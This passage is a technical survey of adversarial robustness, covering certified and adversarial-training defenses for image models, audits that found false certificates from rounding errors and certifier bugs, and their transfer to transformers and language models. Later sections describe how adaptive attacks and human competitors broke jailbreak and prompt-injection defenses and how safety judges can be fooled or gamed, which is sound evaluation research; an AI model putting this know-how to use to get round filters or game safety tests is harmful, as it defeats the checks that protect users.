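The fairest comparison between certified and heuristic defenses uses the same network, dataset, norm and radius for both. Mao and colleagues made this comparison with CNN7 under ℓ∞. The table shows their best certified result in each setting next to the result for their best adversarially trained network.

| Setting | Certified training: clean | Certified training: certified | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: under attack |
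|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.6% | 94.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8% | 64.4% | 89.2% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3% | 35.4% | 79.0% | 42.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 33.2% |

The robustness figures differ by only one to eight points. Clean accuracy differs much more, by 25 points in the hardest setting.

The seven-point gap at 8/255 exists almost entirely because the certified network is less robust to known attacks, not because the proofs are weak. When Mao and colleagues attacked that network, its accuracy was 36.0%, only 0.6 points above its certified accuracy. Even a perfect verifier could not certify more than that 36.0%. Developers gave up some robustness, and a lot of clean accuracy, to get a network that a program can analyze.

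Mao and colleagues tried to certify the first ten test images for each adversarially trained network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none. The 42.5% is therefore only an upper limit on that network's true robust accuracy, although attacks on adversarially trained networks have usually come close to the true value.

Holding the network fixed also hides the main advantage of adversarial training, that developers can scale it up. On CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, its accuracy under attack rose from the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 to about 74% by 2024, with much larger networks and large amounts of synthetic data. The best certified accuracy in the same setting rose from about 32% to 40.4%, so the gap between the two approaches more than doubled, from about 15 points to about 34.

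### What moved the figures

Networks with ℓ∞ certificates based on bound propagation are still small, about the same size as in 2018, and most of the later improvement in their certified accuracy at radius 8/255 came from better tuning. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks have grown to hundreds of millions and then billions of parameters, but their certificates cover only ℓ2 changes that are small relative to the size of the image.

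Much of this difference seems to come from how much each proof assumes about the network. The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the network, so developers could replace a 2019 classifier with a far better one and add a diffusion model without proving anything new. Lipschitz certificates need a limit on every layer, and researchers had to work on orthogonal matrices for years to make billion-parameter versions practical. Bound propagation must track the attacker's possible changes through every unit, and it has benefited least from the growth of ordinary networks.

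Much of the progress also came from heuristic work. Image generators and adversarial training improved smoothing, synthetic training data improved Lipschitz networks, and adding attacks to the training loss improved certified training at 2/255. None of these components has a guarantee of its own, but developers could use them safely because a separate proof checks the finished system. A poor component reduces the number of certificates without making any of them false.

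## Audits of what certificates cover and where they fail

A separate proof protects users from a poor component only if the program that applies the proof is correct. Researchers have tested several of these programs and found that they sometimes issue false certificates. True certificates can also give less protection than users expect, because attackers may use inputs outside the norm ball and users may take a certificate to mean more than it does.

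### Rounding errors

Because computers round numbers, a computed certified radius can be slightly larger than the true one. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples between the two radii.

Their simplest target was a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. If its weights are $w$ and its constant term is $b$, the exact distance from an input $x$ to the boundary is

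$$R = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Jin and colleagues computed this radius in ordinary computer arithmetic and moved the input by that distance straight towards the boundary. They then tried thousands of inputs that differed from the moved input only in their last few digits. Ordinary attacks cannot find such inputs, because the error may appear only in the 13th decimal place.

To test verification programs, researchers moved each image in tiny steps until the network changed its answer, then asked the program to certify the distance they had moved it. Any certificate it issued was wrong, at least for the distance as the computer measured it.

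That measured distance also contains rounding errors, so the table gives two success rates for linear classifiers. The strict rate counts an attack as successful only if a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance lies within the certified radius.

| Certifier and model | Success rate, ordinary arithmetic | Success rate, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
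| Exact formula, linear classifiers for MNIST | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Bound propagation (β-CROWN), network with one hidden unit | 2.6% | not tested |
| Mixed-integer solver, network with 100 hidden units | 15.8% | not tested |
| Randomized smoothing, MNIST | up to 21.1% | not tested |

These rates should all be zero, or close to zero for smoothing, whose certificates have a small chance of being wrong. But they measure only how often an error exists, and most errors are far too small to matter to an attacker. On MNIST, the large drop under the strict rule suggests that most of the successes depended on rounding in the measured distance.

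No fixed safety margin subtracted from every radius is always enough to cover rounding error. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with inputs in the billions, for which the rounding error reached about 1,000. Their repair, rounded interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, always rounds outwards, and reports the lower limit of the radius. It reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. The repair at least doubles the arithmetic, since each number becomes two, and it needs an interval version of every operation the certifier uses.

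Randomized smoothing has a more serious problem. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier for a single number $x$ that performs one check, with $a = 210/255$:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (x - a) + a = x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In exact arithmetic the answer is always 1. On a computer the result depends on the last digits of $x$, because computers store numbers near zero in finer steps than numbers near 0.8. Adding noise to $a$ rounds away the finest digits, so a noisy copy of $a$ passes the check. A noisy copy of 0 often still has those digits, and it fails because the check rounds them away.

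Voráček and Hein smoothed this classifier with noise of strength 0.5. All noisy copies of $a$ passed, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around $a$. The point 0 lies within that radius, 0.82 away from $a$, but the smoothed classifier gives it the other label because only 46% of its noisy copies passed.

The smoothing theorem relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby inputs. On a computer, that overlap can almost vanish for images. Take two CIFAR-10 images that differ by two brightness steps. Suppose that at each of 1,536 positions there is at most a 99% chance that a noisy value from the first image could also have come from the second. The chance that the whole noisy image could have come from either is then at most

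$$0.99^{1536} \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

A base classifier that exploits this can treat the two images quite differently, so the vote at one provides almost no information about the vote at the other.

Voráček and Hein used the effect to build a classifier with false certificates for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The standard procedure certified all of them at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network and use the falsely certified classifier only near known test images. The product would then pass an official robustness test and behave normally on other inputs. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected laboratory tests and polluted less during them.

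Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole brightness step before the classifier sees it. The program draws the rounded value directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, so no stray digits remain. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if the program reuses the same noise for all images, and 31.7 seconds if it draws fresh noise for each. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid, but an unlucky sample may then affect many images.

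Voráček and Hein tested ordinary networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that the repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The published smoothing results are therefore probably about right, unless someone designed the base classifier to exploit the flaw.

### Bugs in a certifier

Certifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published with their Lipschitz networks in 2021. They found two bugs, and a rounding flaw that makes the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with extremely small weights. A constant of zero implies that no change to the input can affect the output, so the certifier certifies every input at every radius.

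The first bug affects the power method, which estimates how far a layer can stretch its input. The method repeatedly multiplies a vector by $M^\top M$, where $M$ is the layer's weight matrix, and rescales the vector to length 1 each time. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added $10^{-9}$ to the length before dividing. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$ shrinks the vector to a length of $10^{-10}$, and rescaling then gives it a length of about 0.09 instead of 1. The vector gets shorter with each repetition, so the estimate is too low.

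To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last layer. These steps cancel out, so the true Lipschitz constant hardly changes, but the program's estimate becomes tiny. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

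The second bug was that the program skipped any class whose score tied the winner's, when it should have compared the winner with every other class. If all the scores were equal, it had nothing to compare and certified the prediction at any radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, where the slightest change can alter the label. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

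The power method also has a flaw that no bug fix removes, because it approaches the true constant from below and a certificate needs an upper limit. For example, if a layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true constant is 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the power method estimates 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997, all of which are too low.

Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead, which approaches the constant from above. It starts with $M_0 = M$ and repeatedly computes

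$$M_{i+1} = M_i^\top M_i, \qquad \|M\|_2 \le \|M_n\|_F^{\,1/2^n}$$

where $\|M_n\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the same layer the limits are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early makes the certified radius too small, which is safe.

The new certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. The proof that the certifier meets its specification does not have to be repeated for each new network. It assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors in its own arithmetic.

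Computing the constants took 17 minutes for a small MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified 95.74% of the MNIST predictions at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old program. On CIFAR-10, at radius 0.141, it certified 46.12%, compared with 46.42%. Since the verified program's limits are safe, the old program could have falsely certified only about 2 in 10,000 MNIST predictions and 30 in 10,000 CIFAR-10 predictions on these networks.

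The larger limitation is that the verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms. Its CIFAR-10 network reached a certified accuracy of 35.95%, while Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% for the best unverified networks at the same radius. The specification also models the network with exact arithmetic, which deployed networks don't use, so one source of rounding error remains.

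These failures refuted particular certificates and the claim that the programs issued only valid ones, but they did not refute any theorem. The smoothing theorem assumes true Gaussian noise, which the computer did not produce, and the Lipschitz theorem requires an upper bound on the constant, which the power method did not supply. As a form of ageing, this counts as refutation, and as with the broken heuristic defenses, the claims were already false when the programs came out.

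After correction, the accuracy of the heuristic error-correcting codes defense fell from 57% to under 5%, while certified accuracy on ordinary networks changed by a few tenths of a point or less. Large certification errors appeared only when someone had built or altered the network to deceive the certifier. A buyer who receives a network from a stranger should therefore run a sound certifier on it, since the supplier's figure may be worthless. Tobler and colleagues examined only one certifier, which is too few to estimate how common such bugs are.

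### Changes outside the certified ball

A correct certificate still covers only the norm ball, and many attacks fall outside it. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) describes several. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern placed in part of an image. In an unrestricted attack, the attacker replaces the whole image with a generated one that people would label the same way. Other attackers alter the physical object before a camera captures it. Mangal and colleagues cite eyeglasses that fool face recognition and patches that cause a vehicle to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

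A change can also leave the ball without being conspicuous. Suppose someone brightens every value in a 224 by 224 color photograph by 5 steps out of 255. Few people would notice, but the ℓ2 distance is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{5}{255} \approx 7.6$$

Randomized smoothing with noise of standard deviation 1 and 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 3.8. Brightening an image can change it by more than that, so these certificates don't rule out that brightening will fool a network, though it may not fool a particular one.

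Small shifts in an image cause the same problem. A handwritten "1" might be a white line 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide on a black background. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels from black to white and 20 from white to black, an ℓ2 distance of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. That is four times the radius at which Tobler and colleagues tested the altered MNIST network, although people would still read the digit as a "1".

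In 2020 Ghiasi and colleagues used this weakness to attack the certificates themselves. They looked for changes that are large under the norm but hard to see, and that place the image well inside the region of a wrong class. The certifier then issues a certificate for the wrong label, and a system that accepts only certified inputs would accept the image.

An altered image with both a wrong label and a certificate comes closer to refuting the certificate than a patch or a rotation does. But the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius around the altered image, and that guarantee holds. All of these attacks therefore make the certificates irrelevant rather than refute them. None of the attacks required new technology. The certificates never covered these threats, even though people could rotate photographs and put stickers on signs before anyone had certified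 a network.

Researchers can extend certification to some of these changes. For rotations, according to Mangal and colleagues, they can limit the parameters of the change instead of the pixels. A certificate might then cover every rotation of up to ten degrees. However, each new kind of change needs its own analysis, and an attacker may combine several kinds or choose one that nobody has analyzed.

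No certificate covers every change that a person would consider unimportant, because nobody has defined that set mathematically. Mangal and colleagues considered using a second neural network to check whether two images mean the same thing, but rejected this as a basis for certification because an attacker might fool the classifier and the second network at once.

### The dispute over security

Cullen and colleagues argue that readers of certification papers can easily forget that attacked inputs can receive certificates too. A certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of class, though papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions agree only if the current prediction is right. If an attacker has already moved an image into a wrong class, the certificate may instead measure how far the image is from being classified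 correctly.

Attacked inputs might tend to have smaller certified radii, since they often lie near a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory supports this as a rule. They worry that a company told it has a "guarantee" will drop its other precautions, and that certification may then provide more "security theater" than security. The main support for this prediction about people's behavior is an analogy with privacy guarantees that companies could use as advertising.

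They also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and they recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. This concern matters less under the field's usual assumption that the attacker has the weights, because such an attacker can compute the certificates anyway. The argument is stronger against a service that keeps its network private but publishes a certified radius with each answer.

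Mangal and colleagues, who include all three developers of the certifier with the bugs, defended certification in 2023. They accept that real attackers may ignore norm limits, but they treat robustness inside a norm ball as a minimal requirement. They also argue that training for it sometimes improves robustness to other changes, and that methods developed for norm balls help researchers define and certify changes such as rotation. They link this kind of robustness to predictions that are easier to interpret and to better handling of unfamiliar data. These are reasons to study norm balls, but they don't show that a certified system is safe from an attacker who uses a sticker.

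The case for proof is stronger than the case for repeated testing, because a new attack can lower a tested accuracy but not a certified one. Mangal and colleagues similarly argue that, when inputs are checked as they arrive, only a certificate rules out that an attacker within the radius has changed the prediction. An attack that fails to change an incoming image's label does not show that the image is safe, and neither does a filter that tries to clean it.

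The objection about attacked inputs does not affect certified accuracy on a test set, where researchers know the correct labels and start from unaltered images, but it does matter after deployment. Human inspection can't guarantee that attackers stay inside the ball, because brightening an image or shifting it slightly can move it outside the ball without people noticing.

Cullen and colleagues suggest that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable signal a user can act on. A system might reject uncertified inputs or send them to a person for review, but Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can deliberately cause the check to fail and make the system less useful. For example, an attacker could flood a review team with borderline images.

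Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate should not be presented as proof that an input is safe. That does not make certification worse than testing, since a heuristic defense also gives no assurance against a sticker attack, and it gives weaker assurance than a certificate against perturbations within the certified radius. The harm they describe comes from how people present certificates, and plainly stating the norm, the radius and the assumed attacker would prevent much of it.

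### Use outside research

There is little sign that certified defenses protect systems in everyday use. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues wrote that practitioners were willing to deploy models with known adversarial weaknesses and that certified defenses were "not widely adopted". Two years later, Cullen and colleagues described certification projects as still at a low level of technology readiness. These statements don't rule out small or unannounced uses, but they give no reason to think that an important system relies on certificates.

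Speed is one obstacle to certification. Mangal and colleagues report that leading programs for certifying networks after ordinary or adversarial training could take up to five minutes per image, and even then settled at most 80% of cases on a small network. According to Cullen and colleagues, companies also have trouble choosing a method because researchers seldom compare how much memory and computing time different kinds of certification require.

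Few systems seem to use certificates, so criminals have had little reason to attack them. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that the programs are secure. Researchers found all the failures described here, mostly on small networks of their own. Much of the scrutiny comes from the University of Melbourne, whose members co-wrote the papers by Jin and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues, and Cullen and colleagues.

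Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, also relies on theorems about random noise and had a similar problem. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the last digits of computer-generated noise could undermine the privacy guarantee. Researchers later corrected the methods and added them to OpenDP, a shared library whose developers check both proofs and code. Cullen and colleagues recommend the same approach for certification.

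## Transfer of both kinds of defense to transformers and language models

The transformer is a network architecture that researchers at Google introduced for translation in 2017. It now underlies nearly all large language models and many image classifiers. Its central component is self-attention, which most networks in the earlier defenses lacked.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Self-attention then updates each token using all the others. From each token $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

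$$o_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies one part of the input by another, whereas the layers in the earlier certification examples multiply the input only by fixed weights. Most of the difficulties in certifying transformers come from this difference.

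### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz certificate needs a limit on how fast each layer's output can change with its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no such limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A small case shows why. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, $s$ and $-s$, and that the queries, keys and values are simply those numbers. The first token's query is 0, so it gives all three tokens equal weight. If the first token now moves slightly away from 0, its output changes at the rate

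$$\frac{\partial o_1}{\partial x_1} = \mathrm{Var}(0, s, -s) + \frac13 = \frac{2s^2 + 1}{3}$$

The rate is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. A small change to the first token moves weight towards the number with the same sign as the change, and the further apart the other two numbers are, the more this shifts the average. Since $s$ can be any size, no constant bounds the rate for every input.

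Limiting the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite again, but Kim and colleagues note that the constant then depends on the permitted range. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the known bounds on this constant also grow with sequence length. Many transformers rescale each token's numbers before attention, which keeps them bounded, but the rescaling divides by their standard deviation. With the usual $10^{-5}$ added to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, this can amplify a small change up to 316 times. Multiplying such factors across many layers makes the certified radius far too small to be useful.

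Kim and colleagues also designed a replacement, L2 attention, which bases the weights on the distance between query and key and does have a Lipschitz constant. Their upper limit on that constant still rises about 23-fold when a text grows from 100 to 10,000 tokens. Developers would also have to train new models to use L2 attention. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that training a transformer to satisfy a global Lipschitz limit suppresses the selective attention that makes it powerful, and that the resulting certificates are too weak to justify losing that power. LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network that reached billions of parameters, has no attention layers.

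### Bound propagation on transformers

Attention required several new rules for bound propagation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, worked out the first set. For a product $xy$ in which $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, they used two flat surfaces as limits:

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

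If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, for instance, the upper limit on their product is $x$. At $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, this limit is 1, although the true product is 0. The attention weights also need limits for an exponential, a sum and a division, and each of these adds some error.

Transformers are also difficult to verify because every token's output depends on every other token. A program that traces bounds back to the input must track every pair of tokens, or 1,024 pairs for a 32-token sentence. Shi and colleagues instead carried the bounds forward through the attention layers, expressing them only in terms of the few tokens the attacker may alter. On small models, this cut the time from over 140 seconds to about 25, with almost the same radii.

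Shi and colleagues tested transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could move the embedding of one word within a ball. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that would change the label. The table shows average ℓ2 distances for ten Yelp reviews.

| Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, new method | Nearest word that changes the label |
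|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The new method from Shi and colleagues was far better than intervals, but as the network grew from one layer to three, its certified radius fell from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. They had removed part of the normalization step to get tighter bounds. They did not attempt BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, because they considered it too hard to verify tightly.

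Progress since then has been slow. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived better limits for the attention weights and tried them on small networks. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the limits on products. In the example with numbers between 0 and 1, $y$ is also a valid upper limit, and so is any mixture

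$$(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,y, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Their program adjusts $\alpha$ for each product until the bounds prove that the prediction holds or time runs out. On six-layer networks, it certified radii up to about 3.6 times those of the 2020 method. They tried no deeper networks and still altered only one word per sentence. They describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

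In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied certification to a much larger model, the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They study the network's internal behavior, such as which token an attention head (one of several parallel attention computations) weights most heavily. Their method certified 41.1% of cases on this model, while attacks failed to find a violation in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

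Two features of this result limit what it proves. Beyond the first layer, the bounds rely on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can be too low even after multiplication. The balls are also tiny, with radii of 0.001 to 0.002, which Zhang and colleagues put at 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. A certificate for such a ball does not cover changing even a single word, because every other word lies outside the ball.

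Hardware also limits verification, because programs usually keep a network's weights and all the bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, divided the weights between two processors, which lowered peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide, fully connected networks without changing the bounds. Dividing the bounds as well saved about half the memory but made them much looser on deeper networks. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey that considers verification as a way to rule out hidden malicious behavior, reports a practical limit of roughly ten million parameters, above which programs run out of time or give bounds too loose to use.

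Bound propagation and Lipschitz methods have aged on transformers by becoming inapplicable, or by applying only to small models and very small changes.

### Smoothing, and the step from images to text

Randomized smoothing transferred to transformers much more easily because its theorem holds for any classifier. The 2022 system with a diffusion denoiser already used a transformer as its ImageNet classifier.

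Text is harder to certify than images because Gaussian noise can be added to pixel values but not to words. The noise can be added to embeddings instead, but the certificate then covers a ball of embeddings, and it is again unclear how the ball's radius relates to changes in wording.

The voting idea still works if the random step deletes words. Suppose a classifier sees only $k$ randomly chosen words of an $n$-word review, and the system takes a majority vote over many such choices. If an attacker replaces $d$ words, the share of choices that include at least one of them is

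$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Replacing a word can change only the votes based on samples that include it. If each vote uses a random five words from a 50-word review, replacing one word can change at most 10% of the votes, so a two-way prediction with more than 60% of the vote is safe. Replacing five words can change about 42%, so the prediction would need more than 92%. The drawback is that the classifier must label a review from a tenth of its words, and a phrase like "not bad" can lose its "not".

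This certificate works for a language model of any size or design, but only on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as "positive" or "negative". It certifies the majority answer across shortened versions of a prompt, and there is no majority if the model writes a different essay for each version. Smoothing therefore transfers well to language models used as classifiers or filters, but poorly to the open-ended writing that most people use them for.

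A verifier cannot check every possible text directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may, in the worst case, have to try all of them. A practical certificate therefore has to restrict the attacker to a set of texts whose structure a proof can use.

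### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) does this for attacks that add text to a harmful request. It uses a filter that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. In the simplest case, the attacker may add up to $d$ tokens at the end. The procedure, called erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system rejects the prompt.

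The proof is short. If the original request is $P$ and the attacker has added a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens, then one of the shortened versions is exactly $P$. The procedure must therefore reject the altered prompt at least as often as the filter rejects $P$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{is-harmful}(P)\big] \qquad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d$$

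If the filter catches 90% of plain harmful requests, for example, adding an ending of up to $d$ tokens cannot lower that rate below 90%. The argument does not depend on the architecture of the filter or of the model it protects, so it will apply equally well to their successors.

Protecting against 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt takes up to 21 runs of the filter instead of one. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens through the prompt, the filter must check the versions left by erasing every possible combination, which comes to 166,751 versions for a 100-token prompt and three added tokens. More checks can also raise the rate of false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, the rate with 21 checks could be between 1% and 21%, depending on how often the errors coincide.

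The guarantee is limited by the filter's accuracy, and it applies only if the altered prompt contains the original request $P$ word for word. If someone rewords the request, erasing parts of the prompt does not recover $P$, and the theorem does not cover whether the filter will recognize the new wording.

People naturally reword a request when a system refuses it. As with images, nobody has a mathematical definition of the changes that preserve meaning, so it is hard to say how to extend a certified defense's proof to cover them.

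### Adversarial training for language models

Adversarial training needs no proof about the architecture, so developers could apply it to transformers directly. The difficulty was again the switch from images to text. The usual attack changes the input in small steps along the gradient, but words are discrete, so there is no valid input partway between one word and another.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, list two adaptations. One is to collect attacks that have worked before and train the model to respond to them properly. The other, sometimes called latent adversarial training, lets the simulated attacker change the numbers inside the network instead of the words:

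$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h_\theta(x) + \delta;\, y;\, \theta\big) \right]$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the internal representation of the prompt $x$ at some layer, and $y$ is the response the developers want, such as a refusal. Gradient steps work because the entries of $h_\theta(x)$ vary continuously. However, a change $\delta$ may not correspond to any possible text, and a reworded prompt may lie far outside the ball. Training on known attacks uses only real text, but it covers only attacks that somebody has already found.

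Rando and colleagues also mention external detectors and random changes to the prompt. They observe that none of these approaches allows formal analysis of a system's security, so the evidence for them consists of tests.

### Re-evaluations of language model defenses

Tests of language-model defenses turned out to be about as unreliable as those for image defenses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated twelve defenses with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; published at USENIX Security in 2026). Some of the defenses address jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its developers' rules. Others address prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for the user.

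Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for instance, reported 2% on a standard set of attacks. The table gives the rates after re-evaluation.

| Defense | Approach | Attack success after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Instructions in the prompt | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions in the prompt | over 95% |
| RPO | Optimized instructions in the prompt | 98% |
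| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | over 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
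| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who defeated every defense they were given. On a comparable subset of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This shows that a defense can withstand a strong automated attack and still fail. It does not show that a typical participant was better than the program, because hundreds of people had many more chances. On images, by contrast, simple programs had reliably outperformed people.

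The rates are not comparable between defenses, because Nasr and colleagues largely followed each original paper's test procedure. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and did not try to measure the least effort needed to break each defense. A defense in the table might therefore still stop careless attackers, which is why Nasr and colleagues think detectors have some practical value.

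Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found much the same for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they re-evaluated eight defenses and got past each one more than 50% of the time.

As with the image defenses, most of these claims were probably false from the start. The original tests, however, were weaker than those for image defenses. Many language model defenses had been tested only against fixed lists of old attack prompts, even though adaptive attacks were standard for image defenses by 2020. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of these defenses worse than it was for image defenses a decade earlier.

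The failure of the three trained defenses does not refute adversarial training in principle. Nasr and colleagues compare them with early image defenses that trained on weak or precomputed attacks and also failed. The version that worked for images searches for a new worst-case input at every training step. This search is much harder with text, so it remains unclear whether anyone can fully apply the method to language models.

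The more recent *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) tests the models themselves in 21 scenarios where one language model attacks another and adjusts its approach after each reply. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3 to 19.0% of the time within 15 attempts, so a single-attempt test would have made the models look almost perfectly safe.

These rates are well below those Nasr and colleagues reported, but the scenarios and the attackers' budgets are different, so the gap is weak evidence that newer models are more robust. Models with similar overall rates can also differ widely in a single scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both frontier models from early 2026, had overall rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and only 7% on GPT-5.4.

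### Why testing became harder

For images, researchers could agree on a ball of radius 8/255 and compare defenses inside it. For language models, they usually let the attacker submit any text. Rando and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear what should count as an attack. For example, if a user types harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing from it.

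Searching for attacks is also harder because text is discrete. This weakens the check that an attack should always succeed when its changes are unlimited. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even unlimited automated attacks on language models often fail without considerable human effort. A failed attack may therefore be due to a good defense or a poor attack, and there is no simple way to tell which.

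Finally, it is harder to tell whether an attack succeeded on a language model than on an image classifier, because test images come with labels, while people can disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing. Rando and colleagues add that some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model. In the extreme case, a defense could use the same judge internally to block every output the judge would flag as harmful, and would then get a perfect score.

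A defense must also leave the model useful, since a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by most measures of harm. Usefulness is harder to measure than accuracy on a set of photographs. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a published test may be testing a different system.

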